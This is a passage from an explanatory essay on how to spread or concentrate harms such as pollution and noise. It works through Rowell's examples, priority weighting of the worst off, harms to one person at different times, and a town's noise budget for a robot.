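If harm starts afresh each year, rotation does as little harm as always choosing Larry, and each man suffers 7 units of harm over the three years. If harm depends on the total received, rotation does as much harm as sharing, because each man receives three units either way. Silica dust and asbestos fibres can stay in the lungs for years, so the right-hand column is probably more accurate for the pollutants Rowell mentions.

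Under habituation, the total harm depends on how long each turn lasts. In the earlier model, twenty incidents in a row at one household cause 2.0 units of harm. Ten in a row at one household and then ten at another cause 4.0, while alternating between them at every step causes 14.2. Long turns therefore keep most of the reduction in harm from concentration and still divide the burden equally.

### How much should the worst-off person count?

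Rowell cites Matthew Adler, who argues for giving extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. With her numbers, sharing becomes better than concentration if each unit of Larry's harm counts more than $12/7$ (about 1.7) times as much as a unit of harm to someone who suffers only 4. If the extra weight applies only to the part of his harm above 4, that part must count more than $8/3$ (about 2.7) times as much.

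Another way to give priority to the worst off is to square each man's harm before adding up, so that large individual harms count disproportionately:

| Units received | Total harm | Sum of squared harms | Largest individual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 48 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 10 | 52 | 6 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 7 | 49 | 7 |

Squaring makes sharing very slightly better than concentration, and makes the compromise worse than either. With any power below about 1.96, concentration would be better than sharing. Squaring is a strong form of priority, because it counts an increase in one man's harm from 7 to 8 as almost as bad as an increase from 0 to 4. Someone who gives the worst off only moderate priority should therefore still accept concentration in Rowell's example, but anyone who considers only the largest individual harm should reject it, however much it reduces the total.

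The same weighting does not protect Larry if he already breathes three units. Giving him three more makes the sum of squares 62, compared with 88 if the men share them and 98 if Tom takes them all. A rule based only on the worst-off person would spare him, but most weaker forms of priority would not, because the new pollution adds so little to his harm. His strongest complaint is about the exposure he already had, and answering it means cleaning up the old factory's pollution as well as deciding where the new units go.

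### When the same person bears the harm at different times

Now suppose that only Larry is affected. He can receive three units in one year or one unit in each of three years, and the harm starts afresh each year. The first plan does him 7 units of harm and the second 12. Larry gets the whole benefit of concentration, so nobody has to compensate him or decide whose turn it is or whose interests should have priority. This makes the case for concentration much stronger than when it shifts harm from Tom and Dick to him.

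His consent still matters, but it is easier to obtain because he can compare two plans for his own life. He may predict his feelings badly, like the people who wanted a break from the vacuum cleaner. He may also have a good reason to refuse. If he would lose his job after one terrible week, three bad weeks could be better for him, and a harm curve that ranks the single week as less harmful omits the job loss.

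The risk of an unexpectedly severe harm and the problem of earlier exposure also remain. A household that has already lost most of a night's sleep loses little more from another noise, so an agent that counts only additional harm will keep choosing that household that night. Considering the household's total harm would reveal the problem.

Harms at different times may also fall on different people. In the western United States, authorities can burn undergrowth in small planned fires, which spread the smoke over many years, or let it build up until it burns in a large wildfire. When Rowell wrote, federal air-quality rules counted the smoke from planned fires but not from wildfires, which gave states a reason to avoid planned fires. Some of those who breathe the later smoke will be children born after the state made its choice. Rowell notes that people living at different times can't negotiate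 over pollution the way neighbouring states can. Similarly, if tenants move often, concentrating a year's noise in one month puts all of it on whoever is living there then.

The robot's budget adds up minutes across all streets, so the robot can shift noise between households as freely as between nights. The town could add a separate limit for each household. The robot could then choose the times that harm each household least, without sparing its neighbours by shifting their noise to it.
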